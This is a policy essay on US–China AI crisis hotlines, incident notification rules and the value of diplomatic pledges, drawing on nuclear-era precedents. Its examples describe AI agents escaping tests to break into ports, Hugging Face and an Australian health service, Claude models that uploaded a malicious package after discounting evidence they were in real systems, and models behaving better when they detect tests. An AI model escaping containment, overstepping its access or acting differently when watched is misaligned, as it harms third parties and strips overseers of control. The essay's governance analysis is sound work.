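Chinese leaders have often declined to talk when Washington most wanted to. After American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, President Jiang Zemin didn't speak to President Bill Clinton for a week. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan island, killing the Chinese pilot and forcing the American crew to make an emergency landing on the island. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who knew senior Chinese officers, but for hours no one would take his calls. China held the 24 crew members for eleven days.

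On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The Pentagon immediately asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China refused. Its defence ministry later said the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for one.

The line has worked at least once when the danger seemed real. In October 2020, American officials learned that China's military feared a surprise attack around the presidential election. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called his Chinese counterpart and reportedly promised that any attack would not come as a surprise. The Chinese general had a strong reason to take the call, since he wanted to know whether war was coming. In 2001 and 2023, by contrast, China had suffered a loss or an embarrassment and was deciding how to respond.

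Ruhl warns that hotlines are hard to evaluate, because governments keep most crisis messages secret and nobody can know how a crisis would have gone without the hotline. Failures may also be easier to find than successes, since an official who can't get through has a reason to complain in public. Still, Beijing's three refusals to answer at tense moments are enough to make an American planner doubt that it will answer next time.

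### Why Beijing doesn't pick up

Many Chinese officers and scholars see an American request for a hotline as a request for permission to keep provoking China safely. They usually compare a hotline to a seat belt that encourages a reckless driver to speed. They argue that the fear of a collision should make Washington fly fewer planes close to the Chinese coast. At a conference in Singapore in 2023, Li Shangfu, then China's defence minister, asked why such incidents happened near China and not near other countries.

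This argument has some logic, but the effect would have to be large. If a working line halved the chance that any one flight led to a crisis, the United States would have to double its flights before China faced as many crises as before. But Beijing objects to the flights themselves, not only to the danger of a crash, and may accept some extra danger to discourage them. It has also used contact as a bargaining tool. In August 2022, it suspended several sets of military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan.

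The objection is weaker for AI accidents. Beijing can't deter an accident, such as an agent escaping from a company's test, by refusing to talk, and in the power-grid example China was the country that needed help. Suspicion could still keep the two governments from talking. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, by an American diplomat, mentions a Chinese state media article that accuses the United States of mixing up AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. If Washington tightened its chip controls again, Beijing might refuse to answer the AI line in protest.

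Even a Chinese officer who wanted to answer might have nothing to say. The Communist Party controls China's armed forces through the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. The defence minister, the usual counterpart of the American defence secretary, doesn't command troops. Commanders share authority with political commissars, and no duty officer would risk telling a foreign government something the leadership might later contradict. Officials first have to establish what happened, agree on a position and send it up for approval.

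This explanation makes silence less sinister. In the first hours it often means that the leadership hasn't decided, and better equipment wouldn't change that.

### Silence, lies and dead lines

A country that expects its rival to answer may neglect its other options. If American officials spend the first two hours of an incident waiting for Beijing to answer, they lose time they could have used to call the Chinese embassy, warn power companies or disconnect a network. They can avoid this by taking those steps while they try the hotline.

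Misreading an unanswered call is more dangerous, and a reliable hotline can carry more of this risk than an unreliable one. Suppose American officials think there is a 20 per cent chance that an incident is a deliberate Chinese attack. They call, and nobody answers. How much that should worry them depends on how often China's desk normally answers, as these invented figures show.

| China's desk | Silent after an accident | Silent after an attack | Chance of an attack, given silence |
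|---|---|---|---|
| Seldom answers | 80% | 95% | 23% |
| Nearly always answers | 10% | 60% | 60% |

Silence from a desk that reliably answers triples the estimate, while silence from one that seldom answers barely changes it. A broken cable on a reliable line could therefore triple the estimate too. Once both sides come to trust a line, it needs a backup route and regular tests that let each side determine whether a fault or a decision caused the silence.

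The other side may also answer and lie. When President Jimmy Carter used the hotline to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops in. Carter said publicly that this was false. The lie did little harm because Carter already knew what had happened, but in an AI incident the caller may know far less.

Officials can protect themselves by asking for statements they can check. "The agent will stop at 4:50" is much better than "we did not intend this". Officials shouldn't lower their defences because of a message that gives them nothing to check.

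Someone could also impersonate one of the governments. In 2025 an impostor used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice in messages to foreign ministers. An encrypted text link is much harder to fake than a familiar voice on the telephone, which is another reason to use one, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1963.

### Designs for an AI line

Ruhl proposed an AI hotline in June 2024, a few weeks after the Geneva talks. It would cover military and civilian systems, and could be a new line or an agreement to discuss AI incidents on the existing ones. In one of his scenarios, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and Washington needs to tell Beijing that the drone's behaviour is unintended. In another, China learns that an AI in a third country has begun to gather money on the stock markets and is trying to reach critical infrastructure.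 He thinks the two governments might then have only minutes to act together.

Besides a hotline, he suggests an agreement, modelled on the 1971 American–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents, that could require each country to tell the other about major training runs and new AI-enabled weapons. A government that did this alone would give its rival useful intelligence, so this part of his proposal is much closer to a hard commitment. Washington could accept the hotline without the notification requirement.

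Al-Sayed considers the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which run day and night and send short messages in fixed formats, as a template. She expects that agreeing on formats would force the two governments to think through technical and organisational problems early. Formats might also help with China's slow approvals, because an officer who may not improvise could still have standing permission to send a form that reads "received, investigating, next message in one hour".

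However, she argues that such a line would be pointless without rules that make companies report incidents to the government. The nuclear centres report what governments do, but a company usually holds the facts about an AI incident. American developers give the government access to their models voluntarily, and some recent break-ins became public only because the companies reported them. "Pointless" seems too strong, since a few telephone calls were enough in the power-grid example. But if companies can ignore the desk's calls, its staff will sometimes be unable to answer questions.

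Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, would add regular meetings to the hotline. Officials would agree on definitions, exchange routine information, set procedures for warnings and review each incident afterwards. Technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists would all take part, and the 2008 defence line would handle military AI in the physical world. The proposal is modelled on maritime safety talks that the two militaries began in 1998. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, also want Washington and Beijing to make a habit of talking. Meetings in quiet periods give officials a reason to use the line before a crisis, though Beijing has suspended the maritime talks before too.

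The two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel. By mid-November, according to EconoTimes, neither had said publicly who would staff it or what should happen after a warning arrived.

The tariff negotiators who run the Dialogue are not an obvious choice to staff a hotline overnight. The State Department already has duty officers at its Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, and CAISI has people who understand the models. On the Chinese side, the Foreign Ministry led the Geneva delegation, the defence ministry has the 2008 hotline, and the internet regulator deals with AI companies. If each government picks the office it finds convenient, an American engineer could be sending server addresses to a Chinese diplomat who has no authority to call a power company.

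## Notifying the rival of AI incidents

In the power-grid example, Chinese engineers found the agent, and their government had to ask Washington what it was. If the developer had noticed first, Washington could have warned Beijing before being asked. Such a warning is an *incident notification*, in which one government tells another about a serious AI accident, misuse or loss of control. Governments can use a crisis hotline for this, but officials have to decide in advance which incidents to report, how soon and in how much detail.

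### From detection to follow-up

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent on computers that should have no connection to the internet. An engineer finds that the agent got online overnight and broke into a Chinese port's booking system.

A developer may learn of an incident late or not at all. Developers run automated monitors, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people reported 38.3 per cent of incidents and monitors caught the rest. Sometimes the victim notices first. Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that an intruder had carried out more than 17,000 automated actions in a matter of hours, and OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers days later, according to KQED. Some misuse leaves no trace at the developer. *When should an AI incident trigger an international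 response?*, by Gomez and Machado, gives the example of state-run influence campaigns that only intelligence agencies and journalists detected.

The company then has to tell its own government. Its lawyers may want to wait until they know exactly what happened, but officials would rather have an incomplete report that morning than a full one in two weeks. In this example, the company calls CAISI at 10 a.m.

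Officials must now decide whether the incident is serious enough to report to Beijing. They could wait for measurable harm. An unsigned policy memo, *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, would have governments report within 48 hours if an AI system kills or seriously harms more than one person, costs more than $200,000 or disrupts critical infrastructure for over an hour. The financial threshold is low enough to catch many ordinary data breaches. Yet the port incident wouldn't qualify on Wednesday morning, when a warning would help most, because nobody has been hurt and the port is still working.

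*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes three triggers that don't require harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's files, and the developer's loss of control over the model. The idea comes from the World Health Organization's rules, under which a country must report even a single case of smallpox. For other incidents, officials would consider how severe the harm is, whether it can spread across borders and whether it is reversible. A near miss could lead to a lower-level alert.

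Gomez and colleagues applied their criteria to ten documented incidents and found that five warranted international coordination, two an alert and three no international response. The last group included an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, even though help with chemical weapons is an automatic trigger. Two governments could therefore accept the same criteria and still disagree about a particular case.

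Elmgren and Koh propose a stricter standard in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. They would limit the channel to sudden events that endanger life or property and require an urgent, large-scale response, and would exclude clearly hostile acts by a state. The port incident might not meet that standard, but it meets the loss-of-control trigger, so in this example the Americans decide to send a notice.

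A notification sent quickly will contain some errors. Officials can deal with this by reporting in stages, as in the European Commission's draft forms. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the first report has to give only the likely cause, and a final report gives the definitive one.

### A model notice

At noon the American desk could send something like this:

> This is our first notice, sent Wednesday at 12:00 Washington time, and details may change. An AI agent belonging to an American company left a test at about 02:00 today and entered your port's booking system. It collected passwords, and on at least one server it left software that could let an intruder back in. Its traffic came from the two addresses attached. The company shut the agent down at 09:40. We advise you to disconnect the server and change all passwords on the booking system. We do not know of any damage to cargo or safety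 equipment. We will send the next message by 18:00 Washington time, or at once if we find the agent's software elsewhere.

The notice gives enough detail for the port to protect itself and for Chinese engineers to check the story against their own records. It leaves out the names of the company and the model, how the agent escaped, how the company found out, and anything American intelligence already knew about the port.

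The hardest detail to leave out is the flaw that let the agent in, because the port needs to close it. But if other companies use the same software, a full description would tell Chinese hackers how to break into all of them. The Americans could tell the software's maker first and send Beijing the details when a fix is ready. Withholding the details only gives the maker limited time, because Chinese engineers may work out the flaw from the traces on the server.

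In follow-up messages, the company would correct mistakes, answer questions and say when it believes the incident is over. After a few weeks, the two sides could go over what went wrong. If the company has found that a badly configured firewall let the agent out, for example, Chinese developers can check their own firewalls without learning anything about the model.

### Reporting duties at home

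Governments already require companies to collect much of this information. The main rules differ most in their deadlines.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline after discovery |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | a "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | a "serious incident" | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other cases |
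| EU AI Act, most powerful general models | a "serious incident" | "without undue delay" |
| China's cybersecurity reporting measures | a network incident above a set level of severity | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other operators |

The United States has no federal law that specifically requires companies to report AI incidents. California, New York and Illinois have passed state laws that do, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's law takes effect in January 2027. It uses California's definition of an incident and gives companies 72 hours to report one.

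A California incident report is short. Under the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, it gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. An official could turn that into a first notice to Beijing in a few minutes. The state exempts the reports from public records requests (CalMatters, 2025), which should make companies less afraid to write them.

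But the law doesn't cover many of the incidents that another country would want to hear about. Of its four kinds of critical safety incident, listed by Sidhu and colleagues, three require actual harm, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. A state official told a hearing in August that the attack on Hugging Face by 700 OpenAI agents "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. OpenAI, which once opposed the law, has since asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

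Companies also send their reports to California's Office of Emergency Services rather than to the federal government, which conducts diplomacy. The office may forward them to the federal government but doesn't have to, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). If the United States had promised to notify China within 48 hours of an incident's discovery, a company that took the full 15 days it is allowed would make the government 13 days late.

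European rules come closer to what a notification system needs. The EU AI Act sets fixed reporting deadlines for high-risk systems, such as software that helps run a power grid, but the EU is still phasing them in. For the most powerful general models, a voluntary code of practice adds specific deadlines to the Act's requirement to report "without undue delay", including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's files. Many other governments have no rule. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) recorded 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents and 78 confirmed absences.

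China's deadlines are far shorter, but they come from cybersecurity rules that took effect in November 2025 and cover AI only when it damages networks or data. They would not apply if someone used a model to learn how to grow a dangerous virus. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to report illegal content they discover, but don't specify within how many hours. Elmgren and Koh add that China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, so Beijing is at least preparing for them.

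In the port example, Chinese engineers who found serious damage would have an hour to tell their government, because a large port probably counts as critical infrastructure. The American developer might legally wait two weeks, or never report at all. The Chinese government could therefore know about an American agent in a Chinese port long before the US government did. To notify China reliably, the White House would have to make American companies report faster, which would help Americans whether or not China sent notices in return.

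### What a notice gives away

A country that keeps a hotline already has the staff and the line, so the main drawback of notifying a rival is what the rival learns. A notice can reveal a weakness, such as a failure in the software that manages the American navy's spare parts. It can also reveal a secret capability. If an AI agent got into a port through an unknown flaw, the rival can infer that the agent is able to find such flaws. And if the incident happened in the rival's own laboratory and the sender knows about it only through spying, the notice can expose a source of intelligence.

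Suppose that Chinese officials who find an unexplained American AI agent retaliate 20 per cent of the time, that a notice reduces this to 4 per cent, and that retaliation does the United States 50 points of harm on an arbitrary scale. If the chance of discovery is *p*, the expected harm from silence is 0.2 × 50 × *p* = 10*p* points. A notice makes discovery certain, so its expected harm is 0.04 × 50 = 2 points, plus the harm from whatever it reveals. On these rough figures, silence is worse when *p* is above 20 per cent, and this threshold rises with the harm from what the notice reveals.

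If the contents are worth 1 point to China, the Americans should send the notice when the chance of discovery is above 30 per cent. At 5 points, the threshold rises to 70 per cent, and at 8 points or more, they should never send it. The calculation leaves out the damage that the port could prevent if it were warned. Counting that damage would make notifying more attractive, especially if the agent could spread back to American networks.

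None of these numbers depends on whether China reports its own incidents, so a promise to send notices can be worth keeping even if China sends none. Whether it is depends on which incidents the promise covers.

| Incident | Cost of silence | Cost of disclosure | Which costs the sender more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's agent enters the rival's networks | the rival finds it and suspects an attack | the rival learns that a test went wrong | silence |
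| Criminals steal a powerful model | they attack both countries | embarrassment and a hint of what the model can do | silence |
| A terrorist gets help with a contagious disease | an epidemic spreads | little, if the notice omits the method | silence |
| A laboratory stops an agent before it gets out | almost nothing | a weakness or a useful technique | disclosure |
| A military system fails | high if the rival can see the failure | a weakness the rival could exploit | depends on what the rival can see |
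| A spy learns of an accident in the rival's laboratory | high if the accident could spread | the loss of the source | depends on the danger |

A country could easily keep a promise to report only the incidents in the first three rows, even if its rival reported nothing. A promise to report every serious incident would be hard to keep alone because it would also cover military failures, so the country would be giving its rival military intelligence without getting any in return.

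Governments can sometimes warn a rival without revealing a source. In March 2024, the United States told Russia that extremists might attack a large gathering in Moscow. President Vladimir Putin publicly dismissed the Western warnings as blackmail. Three days later, gunmen from Islamic State killed more than 140 people at a concert hall. The warning didn't prevent the attack, but the United States had no reason to regret sending it.

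### Three disclosures from 2026

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached records tied to individual patients, according to EconoTimes. But the Australian government didn't hear about the break-in until September. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

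Here silence clearly did more harm than disclosure would have. A short message in June would have revealed little beyond an embarrassing mistake, while the delay helped turn a minor breach into a political dispute with an ally. Australia had no reason to suspect an American attack, but if the agent had entered a Chinese health database, officials in Beijing might have spent the summer trying to work out which American agency was behind it. The case also shows why a deadline that runs from discovery isn't enough, since a company that takes two months to notice a break-in can still meet the deadline by reporting it the next day.

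Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where programmers download ready-made code. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

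A malicious package in a public repository is a good reason for one government to notify the other, because a programmer in Shanghai could download it as easily as one in Seattle. The notice would be most useful in the first few hours and would need to include only the package's name and advice to delete it. Anthropic later published much more, including an account of its own mistakes. Companies can evidently describe how an accident happened without revealing how they build their models, though Anthropic had time to choose what to publish.

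The third case is harder because nothing had gone wrong. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) says that they told the American government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public and said that the newer American standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected. Both companies will move to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than planned.

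The statement works much like a redacted notice. A Chinese bank can start replacing old cryptography without knowing how the attack works. Publishing the method would expose everyone who hasn't switched yet, including many Americans, and would end any chance of Washington using it for spying. But Chinese mathematicians now know from the statement that there is an attack to find. They might have found it anyway, since two companies did so independently.

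Washington told some governments more than others. It briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). There was no public sign that Washington had privately warned Beijing. Briefing a Chinese company privately would hardly have kept the discovery secret from the Chinese government, because Chinese rules from 2021 require companies to report flaws in their own products to the industry ministry within two days.

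### The 1986 nuclear convention

The closest precedent came out of the Chernobyl disaster, which the Soviet government tried to keep quiet. The reactor, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. Two days later, a worker at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden set off a radiation alarm, and Swedish scientists traced the contamination to the Soviet Union. The Soviet government made its first public statement that evening, almost 68 hours after the explosion. By then, neighbouring countries had lost time they could have used to protect people, for example by keeping cows off contaminated grass.

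Diplomats finished the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident within five months of the 1986 Chernobyl accident, and it came into force that October. The United States, the Soviet Union and China all joined. A country must report an accident even if no one abroad has been harmed yet, provided that radioactive material has escaped or is likely to, and could reach another country in amounts that matter for its safety.

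The country must notify the states that may be affected "forthwith", either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The first message gives the time, place and nature of the accident. Later ones cover the probable cause, the amount and type of material released, the weather, radiation measurements and protective steps. Under the convention, the country must share what its neighbours need to protect themselves, but it doesn't have to disclose the reactor's design. The receiving government may use the information freely unless the sender provided it in confidence.

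As a compromise over military secrets, the treaty requires countries to report accidents at any nuclear reactor, wherever it is, including on a submarine, but a separate article makes reporting nuclear weapons accidents optional. The five recognised nuclear powers said they would report those voluntarily. On 3 October 1986, a week after the signing, an explosion crippled the Soviet submarine K-219 in the Atlantic with nuclear missiles on board. Moscow told Washington the next day that there was no danger of a launch or a nuclear explosion. American forces could see the submarine on the surface, so Moscow would have hidden little by staying silent.

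The convention's later record is mixed. Japan informed the IAEA of the emergency at Fukushima on the first day, 11 March 2011, although South Korea complained weeks later that Japan had not warned it before releasing contaminated water into the sea. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe picked up radioactive ruthenium, and no country reported an accident. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia runs the Mayak nuclear complex, but Russia denied responsibility. The levels in Europe were too low to harm anyone, so it isn't clear that the convention required a report. The convention also contains no penalty for failing to report.

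Notices can also cause trouble. In June 2008, Slovenia used a similar European system to report a coolant leak at its Krško nuclear plant. No radiation had escaped, but the alert caused alarm across the continent. Austria also first received a form wrongly marked as an exercise.

Such a convention would suit AI less well in one respect, because AI incidents can be easier to hide. Anyone with a detector can pick up radiation from a nuclear accident, which gives governments a reason to report it early. A break-in leaves traces for the victim to find, but the theft of a model's files may leave none outside the developer's own computers. Governments therefore have the least incentive to report such a theft, and a pledge to do so would have to depend on their fear of what the thieves might do.

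### What the US–China channel leaves open

In September, Bessent proposed a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Neither government has published a definition of such incidents. The Medicare break-in might not qualify, and the cryptographic weaknesses might be a security matter but not an incident.

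It is also unclear whose incidents count. According to EconoTimes, Bessent later spoke of each government reporting incidents involving its own models. That covers an incident involving an American AI agent in a Chinese port. It doesn't settle who should give notice if a criminal in a third country alters a Chinese open-weight model and uses it to attack an American hospital, or whether military systems count.

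The governments have published no deadline, no form for the message and no rule on what the receiver may do with it. Without a rule on use, governments could be less candid. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that on 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of running "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. If one of those companies lost control of a model, Beijing might fear that Washington would use its notice as evidence in the next accusation. A confidentiality rule like the one in the nuclear convention would help a little.

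Companies have no announced role in the channel. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private-sector involvement was missing. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing was more hopeful, because the two sides need only admit that they share vulnerabilities and can start the channel before they trust each other. He would begin with named contacts, emergency procedures and a way to classify incidents.

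Negotiators could classify incidents the way the nuclear compromise does. Each side would have to report a short list of incidents, such as a company's agent running uncontrolled in the other country's networks or the theft of a dangerous model, and could choose whether to report military failures. Negotiators would still have to decide how certain a government must be before it sends the first message.

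## Why promise what a country would do anyway

Officials could spend months agreeing on such details, which seems like a lot of work for warnings that each country has its own reasons to send. If two countries would test their models anyway, they are in what Keohane called harmony, and signing a pledge doesn't change what either does. A signature doesn't seem to be much evidence of good intentions either, because a government with bad intentions could sign just as easily.

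MacCarthy and Schonander think Biden and Xi each already considered it wise to keep people in control of nuclear weapons before their 2024 statement on the subject, and that their officials negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

### Why easy promises reassure so little

Two countries that both want peace can still end up in an arms race if neither is sure what the other wants. Theorists call this the *security dilemma*. A country can try to escape it by sending a *costly signal*, an act that reveals good intentions because a country with bad ones would lose too much by doing it. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) explains a model of such signals by the political scientist Andrew Kydd and tests it in a laboratory.

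In the model, each country is either benign or hostile and knows only its own type. The two countries meet twice, and each time they simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or cheat. A benign country likes mutual cooperation best, while a hostile one would rather cheat a partner that cooperates.

| Outcome | Payoff to a benign country | Payoff to a hostile country |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
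| It cheats alone | 1 | 2 |
| Both cheat | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates alone | −1 | −1 |

If the countries met only once, a benign one would cooperate only if it saw at least a 50 per cent chance that its partner was benign too. Adding a first meeting with lower stakes lets each country find out whether the other is benign. Those stakes have to be high enough that a hostile country cheats, but low enough that a benign one will risk cooperating.

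Suppose each country sees a 20 per cent chance that the other is benign. With the payoffs in the table, the first meeting reveals whether each is benign or hostile if its stakes are between 40 and 67 per cent of those in the second. If they are only 10 per cent, a hostile country has a reason to cooperate at first, because it gives up little and may be able to cheat a trusting partner later. Kydd concluded that benign countries can find suitable stakes however little they trust each other. But the range narrows quickly as trust falls. If each sees a 10 per cent chance that the other is benign, the range is 20 to 25 per cent.

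A no-regret pledge reveals little about a government's intentions. Even a hostile government would keep a pledge to test its own models, because testing protects its own cities. Negotiators can't solve this by asking for a bigger testing programme if the country running it still benefits overall.

Reassurance is also harder in practice than in Kydd's model. The players in Yoder and Haynes's experiment did best at intermediate stakes, as Kydd predicted, but they cooperated much less often than his model implied. They remained quite unsure about their partners even after the clearest signals, and pairs of benign players often ended up competing. Players who began with less trust cooperated less, and officials in Washington and Beijing have far more reason for suspicion than strangers in a laboratory.

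Breaking a promise can also hurt whoever made it. *Summary of Decoding Intentions*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts a pledge as a costly signal if backing down would harm its maker politically, financially or in reputation. A president who announced a testing pledge on television would look foolish if American companies then ignored it. This makes a public promise somewhat more credible than a private one, but only if someone is likely to find out about a breach.

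*Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* suggests that words alone can reassure a rival when businesses make expensive changes because they expect the two countries to cooperate. A leader who plans to cheat has a reason to keep quiet, since a false promise would lead companies at home into a costly mistake. The AI pledges require few changes of this kind. Companies may hire more testers, but would need most of them anyway.

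A country's choices at home may reveal more about it than its diplomacy does. According to Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*, the political scientist Roseanne McManus and her coauthors argue that a rival can't exploit such choices, so they often build trust better than arms reductions do. In December 1986, for example, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev let the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov return to Moscow from internal exile. The Soviet Union gave up no missiles, but the decision impressed some Americans who had doubted that Gorbachev was different from his predecessors.

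Like Sakharov's release, testing one's own models is a domestic choice that a rival can't easily exploit. But the release was informative because a more repressive government would not have allowed it, whereas even a hostile government wants to know whether its models are dangerous. Testing is therefore better evidence that a government is careful than that it is friendly. That is still useful to know, because an AI agent that escapes from a careless laboratory can do damage whatever its government intended.

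### What keeping and breaking a pledge reveal

In a hypothetical group of 200 governments, half are cooperative and half are hostile, and all of them make an easy pledge. Five of the cooperative governments break it, perhaps because an agency disobeys or a company hides a bad result. Thirty of the hostile ones break it because they want to protect a secret programme or save a few weeks.

Of the 165 governments that keep the pledge, 95 are cooperative, so seeing a government comply should raise an observer's estimate of the chance that it is cooperative from 50 to only about 58 per cent. Of the 35 that break the pledge, five are cooperative, so a breach should lower the estimate from 50 to about 14 per cent.

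The table adds two variations, again with invented numbers.

| Pledge | Cooperative governments that break it | Hostile governments that break it | Chance of being cooperative after a clean record | Chance after a known breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, and every breach comes to light | 5% | 30% | 58% | 14% |
| Easy, and half of breaches come to light | 5% | 30% | 53% | 14% |
| Hard, and every breach comes to light | 20% | 90% | 89% | 18% |

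Keeping a hard commitment is much stronger evidence of good intentions than keeping an easy one, because few hostile governments would keep a hard one. A clean record on an easy pledge is weak evidence, especially when breaches are hard to see. A longer record adds little, because a hostile government that finds the pledge convenient this year will probably find it convenient next year too. Five clean years would raise the chance of good intentions to 82 per cent only if each year were an independent test.

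An easy pledge is more useful for warning other countries when it is broken than for reassuring them when it is made. A government that breaks a hard commitment can say the burden was too heavy, but it can't use that excuse for a promise that was in its own interest.

### Shared definitions and contact points

Some promises are useful because they help everyone settle on the same choice, not because they reveal anyone's intentions. Pilots and air traffic controllers who don't share a language speak English on international flights. A French pilot might prefer French, but would gain nothing by being the only one to use it. Arthur Stein used the term "coordination" for cases like this, where making the same choice matters more than which choice it is.

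Suppose Washington and Beijing have each drafted a form for incident warnings. If both use the American form, the United States gains 3 and China gains 2. If both use the Chinese form, the values are reversed. If each uses its own, officials misread the warnings and neither side gains anything. Without an agreement, both governments might well stick to their own forms. Once they agree on the Chinese form, the United States has no reason to cheat, because returning to its own form would reduce its gain from 2 to 0. The promise changes what happens because each government's best choice depends on which form the other uses.

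Definitions are a similar problem. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay by Charlie Andrade, proposes that no AI system should improve itself without human approval, help design weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks on its own. Andrade wants CAISI and its Chinese counterpart to agree on what words such as "help" and "autonomous" mean. Otherwise, if a model summarises a published paper on a dangerous virus, American testers might count that as help and Chinese testers might not. Both governments could then announce that their models had passed while using different standards.

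He points to aviation, where technicians agreed on how to measure safety before governments agreed on how to act on the results. Similar work on AI could happen in SC 42, an international standards committee that includes engineers from both countries. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, also expects that tests will need common standards because AI companies sell across borders. The benefit is modest for now because the leading American and Chinese laboratories do little business in each other's countries, though they do compete for customers in Southeast Asia and the Middle East.

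Coordination can still fail. In the example with the forms, each government would hold out for its own, and a definition can matter much more than a form if it decides whose models fail. Contact points look easier. Andrade thinks a channel for warnings needs only one empowered official on each side. The difficult part of his proposal is giving the official that power, because a Chinese duty officer usually has little authority to answer without approval.

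### Learning what the other side understands

A pledge also gives officials a reason to question each other. Sheehan argues that talks can build confidence in the other side's understanding, even if not in its intentions. American officials can't simply believe Chinese officials who claim to take a danger "very seriously", but he writes that a conversation often makes clear whether the other side has really thought about the problem.

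An American official might ask, for instance, what Chinese testers do when a model detects a test and behaves better than usual. Somebody who has run such tests will be able to describe a case, but somebody who has only read a briefing probably won't. Suppose the chance that China tests seriously for this is 50 per cent. If serious testers answer well nine times in ten and others three times in ten, a good answer raises that chance to 75 per cent. A clean record on an easy pledge would raise it less, because a country can keep an easy pledge without any expertise, whereas it is hard to fake expertise without acquiring some.

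Officials can learn a good deal without any talks. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites figures from Concordia AI, the consultancy that helped write the Chinese risk framework. Chinese researchers published about 60 per cent more papers on the safety of advanced AI in April 2026 than in June 2025. Yet only five of the ten leading Chinese developers reported safety test results alongside any release over the past year. Officials could use talks to find out whether the other five have the very different problem of running no tests or simply didn't publish the results.

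Learning from a rival can also help a country at home. Sheehan wants American officials to study how China registers models and how it brings companies, academics and government experts together to write technical standards. He doesn't want them to copy the censorship that came with the system. In his view, Chinese policy experts have always been willing to borrow good ideas from the United States.

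A government may understand a danger and still not act on it, and the experts who attend talks may have no influence over the people who decide. Governments can also question each other without promising anything. The chance to learn from each other is therefore a better reason to hold talks than to sign pledges, although a pledge to test for a particular danger makes it harder for officials to arrive with nothing to say about it.

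### Binding later governments and reluctant agencies

The next president could have cancelled Nixon's order to give up biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, made giving them up an international obligation, and an American law signed in 1990 made it a crime to develop or possess them. A president who wanted the weapons back today would have to deal with both the treaty and the law.

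The same history shows why agencies need watching even when a president means what he says. In 1975, a Senate committee questioned CIA officials about roughly 11 grams of shellfish poison that the agency had kept after Nixon ordered the government to destroy its toxins. A written promise won't prevent such noncompliance, but it gives legislators and journalists a specific commitment to ask about.

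Other promises have bound later governments much less. Trump took the United States out of the Paris climate agreement, Biden took it back in, and Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office in 2025. He cancelled Biden's main executive order on AI the same day. A sentence in a summit fact sheet is weaker than either, because a president can ignore it without announcing it. An AI pledge will probably outlast an administration only if Congress writes it into law, as it did for biological weapons.

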